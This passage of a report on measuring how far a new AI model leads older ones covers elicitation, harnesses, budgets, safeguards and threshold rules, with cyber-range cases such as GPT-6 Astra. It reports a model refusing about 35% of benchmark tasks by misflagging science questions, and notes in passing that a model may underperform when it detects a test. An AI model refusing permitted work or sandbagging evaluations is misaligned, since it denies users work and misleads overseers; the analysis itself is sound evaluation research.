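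A fair comparison requires scoring both the old and the new model with standard elicitation and again with best-effort elicitation. Suppose an existing model, Elm, and a new one, Willow, take a test of 100 hacking exercises.

| | Standard elicitation | Best-effort elicitation | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm (old) | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| Willow (new) | 52 | 75 | 23 |
| Gain from the model | 12 | 17 | |

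If Willow's developer spends weeks getting the best out of it and then looks up Elm's standard score, it will report a lead of 35 points. That figure combines two gains:

75 − 40 = (75 − 58) + (58 − 40) = 17 + 18

The better model accounts for 17 points and the extra effort, which would have helped Elm too, for 18. Comparing Willow's standard score with Elm's best makes the opposite mistake and puts Willow six points behind.

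The model's share is 12 points with standard elicitation and 17 with best effort, because Willow gains five points more than Elm from best-effort elicitation. Stronger models can often make better use of tools. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, run its own code, the model built planners, search programs and small software libraries for individual games. A model that couldn't write working code would have gained nothing from being allowed to run code.

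A regulator that requires extra testing for leads of more than 15 points would therefore require it for Willow based on the best-effort scores but not the standard ones. For a rule about serious misuse, the best-effort scores are the better choice because a determined attacker will also work to get the most out of the model. The standard scores are closer to what a casual user would get. All four scores have sampling error, so a difference as small as five points may be due to chance.

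### How much elicitation can add

Testers knew in 2024 that elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, could change its ranking. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview that year, the model at first scored far below GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. METR then spent four days building tools for o1-preview, which brought it level with the best public model.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues had proposed a way to measure such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the new tool or technique. If each doubling of training compute adds g points to a score and a tool adds s points, then

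equivalent increase in training compute = 2^(s / g)

If each doubling of training compute would raise Elm's score by six points, its 18-point gain from effort is equivalent to three doublings, or eight times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. One good tool could therefore improve a model more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggered a new assessment under Anthropic's 2025 policy.

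On ARC-AGI-3, the provider adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and Faisal reports a rise from 49.8% to 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far and use it to plan. It raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. Part of that gain came from second attempts, because games that scored below 80 were run again at a higher reasoning setting and the better score counted.

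Schema reached 99% with two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Karten's *Continual Harness* gives Opus 4.8's score on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard as 1.5%, although that leaderboard uses hidden games.

Extra effort can also greatly improve a downloadable model's performance. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to run on a single graphics card and built a system around it that kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. One version also used further training. The system scored 75.56% on a competition leaderboard, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, though under different conditions. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. A regulator who used such a model's standard score as the baseline could greatly underestimate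 what people can already do with it.

These gains may not carry over to other tasks. The Decoder reported in the spring that, with a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Schema's designers could also study the public games. And because the standard harness discards so much reasoning, a better one can raise scores more on ARC-AGI-3 than on most tests. Testers should therefore build their tools on practice tasks and score the models on tasks they have held back. ARC Prize does a similar check on outside submissions, and for ARC-AGI-3 it accepts a new score only if the results on public and hidden games are within 15 points of each other.

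### Equal money, equal effort or each model's best

Testers comparing two models have to decide what to hold equal. Giving both the same spending limit seems natural, since attackers also have budgets. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show that spending and performance can be related in unexpected ways.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and cost | Provider adapter: score and cost |
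|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the highest-scoring run was also the cheapest, and low reasoning effort did worse than no reasoning. A tester who tried only one setting could have missed most of what the model could do. Every run with the standard harness would have exceeded a budget of $20,000, while four of the six runs with the adapter would have fit within it.

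ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, yet every run in the table cost more than that. If testers hold the old model to a limit and let the new one exceed it, the extra spending may explain part of the new model's lead.

Prices also change for commercial reasons. Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. If a developer halves the price of a model, the model can do twice as much work on the same budget without being any more capable. The lower price matters for a rule about what attackers can afford, but it is little evidence of how unfamiliar the model's abilities are.

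Giving both models the same number of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, avoids the problem of prices. But one model may need far fewer tokens than another for the same work, and the number also depends on the harness. On games that GPT-6 Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. A strict token limit would therefore penalise a model for a poor harness.

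Giving each model the same engineering time, such as four days, controls for the work of building tools. The old model still has an advantage, because thousands of users may have spent a year learning how to get good results from it and sharing what they found. The comparison will therefore tend to understate the new model's lead.

Testing each model with the setup that gets its best score suits a rule about dangerous abilities, but testers can't be sure they have found that setup, and they may run out of time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort, the only setting ARC Prize had time to test. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored eight points higher at maximum effort than at high effort. If Opus 5 would have gained as much, comparing a newer model with Opus 5's published score overstates the newer model's lead by eight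 points.

The choice can change the result even between models that testers have studied thoroughly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable 5.2 leads the testing company Artificial Analysis's index at maximum effort but ties with its rivals at 62 when its effort is set one level lower. In most of the graphs that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2, its models' best scores are similar to those of Anthropic's models, but its models reach any given score at much lower cost. A test with equal budgets therefore favours OpenAI, while a comparison of each model's best score favours Anthropic or produces a tie.

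For a rule about misuse, a reasonable compromise is to find each model's best score within a budget that a serious attacker could afford. The rule should state the budget, the settings testers must try, and when they may stop, for example after two days without improvement. Otherwise a developer could deliberately stop early to keep the new model's score low. The new model may also underperform when it detects a test, so if the baseline's score is accurate, the measured lead is a lower bound on the true lead.

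### Retesting the old model with today's tools

Published scores for an old model usually date from its release, when its users had worse tools. To find out what a new release adds, testers need to run the old model again with the best tools now available. The old score is still useful for tracking how quickly models and tools have improved together.

A score can quickly become outdated, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did. ARC Prize dates the model to 9 July 2026 and lists its ARC-AGI-3 score as 7.78%. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and turning on summaries of long histories. By then, or shortly afterwards, Schema had taken the same model above 95% on the public games.

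GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months after GPT-5.6. Its lead over Sol depends heavily on which of Sol's scores a tester uses. The 23% figure below assumes that OpenAI's tripling would also have held for ARC Prize's hidden games.

| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with the standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 |
| Both with OpenAI's features | About 23% | 99.9% | About 77 |
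| Only Astra with OpenAI's features | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 |
| Sol with Schema on public games, Astra with OpenAI's features | 95.4% | 99.9% | About 5 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlighted the gap between Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. The headline overstates the harness's role, because Astra also scores 55 points higher than Sol when both use the standard harness.

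The row with Schema suggests that a skilled team could already get most of this performance out of the older model. The comparison is imperfect because the games differ and Sol had some second attempts, though ARC Prize considers the public games harder than the hidden ones. Astra came close to 100% with features that OpenAI offers its customers. Its release therefore added much more to what ordinary users could do on this kind of task than to what specialists could do, and a regulator may need to measure the new model's lead for both groups.

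Retesting the old model isn't always practical. Its developer may have withdrawn it, and a full set of tests can cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the model is still available, testers can rerun a sample of tasks with the new tools to estimate how much higher it would score now.

### Testing with safeguards removed

A refusal counts as a failure on most tests, even if the model could have done the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The model flagged science questions as involving cybersecurity or biology, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The evaluators therefore reported one comparison for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and another that also included the tasks Opus 4.8 took over.

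Suppose a model can do 60% of a test's tasks but refuses 35% of all the tasks, regardless of difficulty. It will score 39% if refusals count as failures. Leaving out the refused tasks would raise the score to 60%, but it could also remove the biology and hacking questions that a regulator cares about most.

Testers should remove the safeguards from both models to compare their capabilities, and leave the safeguards on to compare what the public can get from them. The scores without safeguards are more relevant if someone might steal a model's weights or trick it into complying. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A comparison of Mythos 5.1 as the old model with Fable 5.2 as the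 new one could show a drop in hacking ability just because of Fable's safeguards.

Developers can easily test their own models without safeguards, but they usually can't remove a competitor's. If a developer compares its unprotected model with a competitor's public one, refusals will lower the competitor's score and make the new model's lead look too large. An independent tester with access to unprotected versions of both models could avoid this.

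A developer's access terms can also keep an existing model out of a comparison altogether. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required permission to keep the questions, some of which were secret. A comparison limited to verified scores would leave out one of the strongest existing models.

### Gains that arrive after release

A fair test on release day can still understate how far the new model will surpass the old one once people have learned to use it. Developers add features, outsiders build better harnesses, and if the weights are downloadable, anyone can train the model further. The old model has usually had longer to benefit from such work, so the new one often has more left to gain.

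Testers can add an allowance based on how much earlier models improved after release. Suppose Elm scored 46 with the best tools available at its release and scores 58 with the best tools now, a year later. That is a rise of 0.48 in log-odds. If Willow's log-odds rise by the same amount over the next year, its score will go from 75 to about 83. If Elm gains nothing more, Willow's lead will grow from 17 points to 25, so the allowance is eight points. Under a 20-point limit, Willow would pass on its release-day lead but need extra testing once the regulator added the allowance.

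The calculation also has to include the old model's future gains, because many new tools help both models. Schema, for example, worked with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Elm also rose to 62 over the year, Willow's lead would be 21 points and the allowance would be only four points.

One earlier model is a poor basis for a forecast, so testers should look at several and allow for one of the larger gains. The average gain would be too low for about half of new models. A sudden improvement in tools can still exceed the allowance. If a tester had allowed 12 points for later gains when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games, the gain with Schema would have exceeded that allowance by 70 points.

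The allowance should also depend on how long the developer can act on new evidence. A company that hosts its model can retest it every few months and add restrictions if the lead has grown, so it needs to allow only for gains before the next test. A company that publishes weights has to allow for whatever people may learn to do with the model while it remains useful.

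## Two cases: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to put it on general release. Depending on the measure, the model was five months ahead of schedule, seven months ahead or not ahead at all. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, posed a different problem. The company's previous model had never broken into the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, but Astra broke in every time it finished a run.

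### Several measures of one lead

| Measure of Mythos Preview | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | Anthropic's own earlier trend | About 5 months ahead |
| Outside estimates for Epoch AI's public index | The trend across developers | Roughly on trend |
| METR's time horizon | A horizon that doubles every four months | Between 4 months behind and 7 months ahead |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | The trend in cybersecurity since early 2025 | About 7 months ahead |

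For AECI, its own capability index, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight record-setting models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it:

12 × 5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 5.1 months

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, an eight-point lead that equals about seven months of progress. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of schedule.

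These figures are uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to test the model properly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the error bars as "quite large". Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with new sets of benchmarks. If the index were a simple average, this method would produce an interval about half as wide as it should be. Anthropic regards the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

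Anthropic also estimated how much its progress had sped up. The estimates ranged from 1.86 times to about 4.3 times, depending on where it divided the earlier period from the recent one. The highest comes from dividing them at Opus 4.6, which leaves only two models in the recent period, so the rate depends heavily on their release dates. A gain of eight points in two months is 48 points a year, but if Anthropic had made its announcement a month later, the rate would have been 32. An earlier date would also be reasonable, since Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

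METR estimated that the model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This was at the limit of what METR could measure. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model released two months later should reach about 17 hours. METR's interval runs from four months behind that trend to almost seven months ahead of it.

METR's result is therefore consistent with both a five-month lead and no lead, though it counts against the most extreme forecast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted a horizon of 87 hours from the largest AECI speed-up, which is well above METR's interval. Todd's prediction of about 40 hours, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is within the interval.

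### Why the two indices may differ

The outside estimates of Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's public index were converted from Anthropic's AECI scores, so they are not a separate test of the model. Epoch AI had not published an official score when Todd was writing. The conversion may contain mistakes. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that the converted score for at least one older model doesn't match its published score.

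The same data can produce different leads because Anthropic's trend line includes only Anthropic's models, while the public index also covers models from OpenAI, Google and others. Todd points out that Anthropic had been lagging on the public index and may simply have caught up. If the line for all developers were five points above Anthropic's own line in April, a model 5.8 points above Anthropic's line would be only 0.8 points above the line for all developers, or less than a month ahead.

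The two indices also use different benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that AECI includes more programming and more tasks that require many actions in a row, while the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. If so, a model unusually good at programming would do better on AECI. This would matter for a score calculated from Epoch AI's own benchmarks, but much less for one converted from AECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks.

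Neither index shows why Mythos Preview was ahead. Anthropic credits advances by its human researchers and says it can't give details without revealing sensitive research. Todd suspects either chance or an unusually large increase in training compute, since the model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. A developer couldn't repeat such an increase every few months, so the next model might return to the earlier trend.

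### Claude Opus 4.7 and the two frontiers

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the same trend line, which put it less than a month ahead and within the normal variation. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 did not advance the frontier because Mythos Preview already scored higher. The gap between them was about four and a half points.

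However, most customers couldn't use Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6, the model they already had, was on the trend line, Opus 4.7 was about three and a half points better. Opus 4.7 was therefore ahead of Anthropic's public models but behind the frontier when restricted models are counted.

Anthropic's estimate of its speed-up includes only models that set a new record. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, didn't set one and was back on the old trend, so the estimate doesn't reflect it. Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence that the jump was a one-off, because Anthropic had probably done most of the work on it before Mythos Preview could help.

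### Leads in particular fields

Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 also varied from one field to another.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known software flaws | 67% | 83% |
| Simulated attack: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated attack: full completions | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Writing a compiler: complex tests passed | 65.8% | 77.2% |
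| Unpublished AI research task: key insights rediscovered | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The figures for the simulated attack come from the AI Security Institute, and the others are in Anthropic's system card. On one automated biology test, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

Even the CyberGym lead is doubtful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a corrected score of 74% for Opus 4.6, taken from a later Anthropic document. The corrected score reduces the lead from 16 points to nine.

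Epoch AI built a cybersecurity-only index from about 15 benchmarks. On it, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, was about three months ahead, with an interval from one to five. These intervals overlap, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at turning known software flaws into working attacks.

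The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview at a similar level. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated. Because versions of a model can differ in capability, testers need to record exactly which version of each model they compared.

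The expected rate of progress in cybersecurity was also changing. The AI Security Institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then exceeded those projections. A model that doubled the previous best task length would have been eight months ahead at the first rate but less than five months ahead at the second.

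### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic described its reasons for withholding the model in two ways. In the summary of its system card, it attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities", which sounds like a rule based on the size of the lead. But in the introduction, it said the decision was largely due to the model's cybersecurity skills, and it gave the same reason in later passages. Anthropic worried that abilities useful for repairing software could also help attackers if anyone could use the model.

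A footnote adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Under the policy, the model's general lead only required Anthropic to publish an analysis of how the model changed the company's view of the risks. The analysis concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic expected the catastrophic risks from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

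The model's general abilities did affect how Anthropic used it internally. Because early signs of these abilities appeared during training, the company spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before most staff could use it. This was Anthropic's first such check, and it was meant to prevent damage to the company's own systems.

How Anthropic restricted access also suggests that cybersecurity was the deciding concern. It offered the model through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. This gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also planned to release future models with strong cybersecurity skills to the public and to block their most dangerous uses with safeguards, which would do little about a model that was worrying mainly because it was unfamiliar.

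Anthropic would probably have released Mythos Preview if the same AECI lead had come from better translation and mathematics. The comparison with existing models still mattered, but the decision depended on the model's lead in one dangerous skill rather than its AECI lead.

### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a much better defended network. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks. The institute then built a series of harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security controls and no planted way in.

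Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps worked on it with the institute, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
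| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even if that run counted as a failure, the model's success rate would be 92%.

The conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access. The median run took many hours, during which a real security team could have noticed the intrusion.

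The setup error weakens any claim about how the models would do against a real company. It has less effect on the comparison between them if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it might not always succeed. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing so 12 times in a row, so the true rate in this test is probably above 78%. All 12 runs used the same network, so more of them would improve the estimate for Zero Energy but wouldn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a different network.

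Both Astra models got a perfect score, so the test also can't show how far they exceed what Zero Energy requires. Time and cost can still distinguish them, since GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had already identified the danger from its own tests. On 7 August, about four weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold in its safety policy, one level above GPT-5.6 Sol's "High" rating. It later confirmed Astra's "Critical" rating, which no OpenAI model had received before, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it released that model in November.

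A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is to find, without human help, previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a goal. The AI Security Institute said its results supported the rating for both models. Zero Energy is more relevant to the second condition, because success on one simulated network can't establish what a model would do to many real systems.

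Because "Critical" is an absolute threshold, the rating leaves open how much Astra added to what attackers could already do.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tests. On challenges involving real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra at the Easy level, from 15% to 30% at Medium, and from 17% to 39% at Hard. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, Elite. Astra's lead was 49, 15, 22 or zero percentage points, depending on the level. A regulator with a 15-point limit would reach different conclusions at different levels, so it would need a rule for combining the results.

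### How a dangerous ability can appear suddenly

A long attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so a gradual improvement at each step can produce a sudden rise in complete successes. Suppose an attack has n steps in a fixed order and a model has the same chance q of completing each one. If the model stops at its first failure, then

chance of finishing = qⁿ

For 32 steps, the results are:

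| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 31.5 | 97% |

Between the second and third rows, the model becomes only three points more reliable at each step, but its chance of finishing nearly triples.

In real attacks, some steps are harder than others and a model can often try again, but the April test results show a similar pattern. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten. Someone who counted only complete attacks would have seen a new ability appear in April, but could have anticipated it by counting steps.

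General measures can move even more smoothly, because they average over many tasks. METR's later results suggest that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in April and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the trend would reach 40 hours around the end of August, close to when GPT-6 Astra came out. This is only a rough check, because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, but it shows no sign of a sudden jump. On Zero Energy, by contrast, OpenAI's models went from no successes to succeeding in every completed run.

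A release rule based only on a general index could therefore miss the point at which a model gains a dangerous ability. According to The Decoder, the AI Security Institute believes that cybersecurity skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and working independently, even when developers don't train for them directly. If so, developers should test for these skills before every major release, even when the model is intended for ordinary office work.

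Partial scores can give some warning, but they are harder to define for a network like Zero Energy because it has no planted way in, and so no single planned route whose steps testers can count. Testers could still record how much of the network a model controls after a given time. They could also record how much help it needs to finish, since a model that needs one hint is closer to completing the attack without help than one that needs ten.

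### Comparing a new model with existing tools

To measure what a new model adds on a dangerous task, testers should first find out how well people can do the task without it. An attacker may use the best existing model, but may also use ordinary hacking software, hire an expert or combine several models. In earlier work, the AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in 2025, when they had been six to ten months behind. It warned that this finding could not be used to predict whether they would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

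Testers should then run each alternative under equal conditions, including the same starting access. If the baseline model never succeeds, they should report how many times it tried. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 54% chance of failing 12 runs in a row, so 12 failures are poor evidence that it can't do the task at all. An attacker who runs that model 60 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

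This makes the cost of each success a useful measure:

average cost per success = cost of one attempt / chance of success

Suppose an existing model succeeds at an attack in 5% of its attempts, and each attempt costs $60. Its average cost per success is $1,200. A new model that succeeds every time for $168 makes the attack about seven times cheaper. If the existing model had never succeeded, the cheapest alternative might be a human expert, and the new model's cost should be compared with the expert's fee.

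Cost per success can make the existing model look more useful than it is, because each failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders. The AI Security Institute's earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts. Testers could add one by ending a run as soon as the model does something a normal security team would notice.

Project Glasswing shows why comparisons between models need equal budgets. Epoch AI found that the number of serious software flaws reported by 21 organisations rose after Mythos Preview arrived, to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were probably also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

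The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked its code with several AI tools before using Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. This result may reflect the state of the code as much as the model's ability, because the maintainers had already fixed the flaws that the earlier tools could find.

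A fairer test would give the old and new models the same budget and separate copies of software that neither has examined. Testers would count the real flaws each model found and the hours people spent rejecting false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that people spend less time rejecting its false alarms. A test that counted only the flaws would not measure this advantage.

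## Setting the threshold when the measurement is uncertain

Testing a new model gives an estimate of its lead, with a margin of error, but a regulator has to make a definite decision. Suppose a rule requires extra testing for any model that leads its baseline by more than four points on a capability index. A new model called Maple has an estimated lead of three points, with a standard error of two.

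Maple's true lead could still be more than four. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the regulator knows nothing else about Maple, then

chance that the true lead exceeds 4 = 1 − Φ((4 − 3) / 2) ≈ 31%

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x standard errors.

A regulator who uses the best estimate allows Maple's release, because the estimated lead of three points is below the threshold of four. A more cautious regulator uses the upper 90% bound, which the true lead has only a 10% chance of exceeding. This bound is the estimate plus 1.28 standard errors, which comes to about 5.6 points. That is above the threshold, so this regulator blocks the release.

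### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

Which regulator is right depends on which mistake is worse. A miss means letting through a model whose true lead is above the threshold. A false alarm means requiring extra testing for a model whose true lead is below it. If the regulator lets Maple through, the average cost is 31% of the cost of a miss. If the regulator stops it, the average cost is 69% of the cost of a false alarm. Stopping Maple is therefore better when

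cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > 0.69 / 0.31 ≈ 2.2

The same reasoning gives the right cut-off for any ratio of costs. The last column assumes a standard error of two points.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Stop if the chance of exceeding four points is above | Stop if the estimated lead is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.0 points |
| 2.2 | 31% | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 20% | 2.3 points |
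| 9 | 10% | 1.4 points |
| 19 | 5% | 0.7 points |

Comparing the best estimate with the threshold makes sense only if releasing a model that exceeds the threshold is as bad as holding back one that doesn't. Using the upper 90% bound instead implies that releasing a model over the threshold is nine times worse.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to a model after the regulator stops it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's Code of Practice, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods of testing. A developer would lose some revenue from an unnecessary four-week delay, but could lose the model to an unnecessary ban. An estimated lead of three points might therefore justify four weeks of testing but not a ban. A regulator could use the upper bound to decide whether to require testing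 and the best estimate to decide whether to ban the model.

Treating every miss as equally bad is a simplification. A model with a lead of 4.1 points is hardly more worrying than one with 3.9, but a lead of ten could be much worse. Maple has about a 2% chance of leading by more than seven points. If a miss that large were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, that chance alone would justify stopping Maple.

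The upper-bound rule is more likely to stop a model with little or no real lead when the measurement is imprecise. With a standard error of two points, it stops any model with an estimated lead above 1.4 points. A model no better than its baseline would then have a 24% chance of being stopped because of measurement error. If the standard error were one point, the chance would be 0.3%. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many independent questions, and a developer confident that its model has only a small lead would have good reason to pay for them. A best-estimate rule would pass a model with an estimated lead of three points however imprecise the test was.

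The 31% figure also doesn't include what the regulator knows about earlier models. Suppose their leads averaged two points, with a standard deviation of two. Combining that history with Maple's test lowers the best estimate to 2.5 points and the chance of exceeding four to 14%. Stopping Maple would then be worthwhile only if a miss did at least about six times as much harm as a false alarm. A regulator who uses past leads this way should fix the calculation in advance, but be ready to abandon it if a developer changes how it trains models, because small leads in the past are weak evidence about a new method.

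### Combining several measures

Suppose the regulator has three indices instead of one, each with a standard error of two points and errors unrelated to the others'. Maple's true lead is three points, so the rule should let it through. Another model, Oak, has a true lead of six, so the rule should stop it. If the regulator compares each best estimate with the four-point threshold, the results are:

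| Rule | False alarm for Maple | Miss for Oak |
|---|---|---|
| One index alone | 31% | 16% |
| Any one of three exceeds four | 67% | 0.4% |
| Two of three exceed four | 23% | 7% |
| All three exceed four | 3% | 40% |
| The average exceeds four | 19% | 4% |

When any one measure can trigger the rule, there are almost no misses, but most models like Maple get extra testing. Requiring all three to agree reduces that testing but increases misses. Averaging the measures leads to fewer misses and less extra testing of models like Maple than using a single index, because errors in different directions partly cancel.

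Averaging the indices helps less when their errors are correlated, as they will be if the indices use many of the same benchmarks. If the correlation between any two indices' errors is 0.5, the average gives a false alarm for Maple 27% of the time and misses Oak 11% of the time, which is not much better than one index alone.

The table also assumes that all three indices measure the same ability. If they measure separate dangers, an average can hide a large lead in one of them. A model that leads by nine points in hacking and by none in biology or AI research has an average lead of three, so it passes. A weighted score that gave hacking half the weight would catch this model but could miss one with the same lead in biology. It is better to average repeated measures of each danger separately and trigger the rule if the lead in any one of them exceeds the threshold.

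Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, the developer chooses a maximum score for each of several benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and dangerous abilities. A model that reaches any of these scores needs much fuller testing. METR advises setting the scores cautiously low because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

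The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of benchmarks. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of triggering each of ten unrelated tests, it has a 40% chance of triggering at least one. To keep the overall rate near 5%, each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, which requires higher thresholds and therefore leads to more misses.

### Adding a floor and a ceiling

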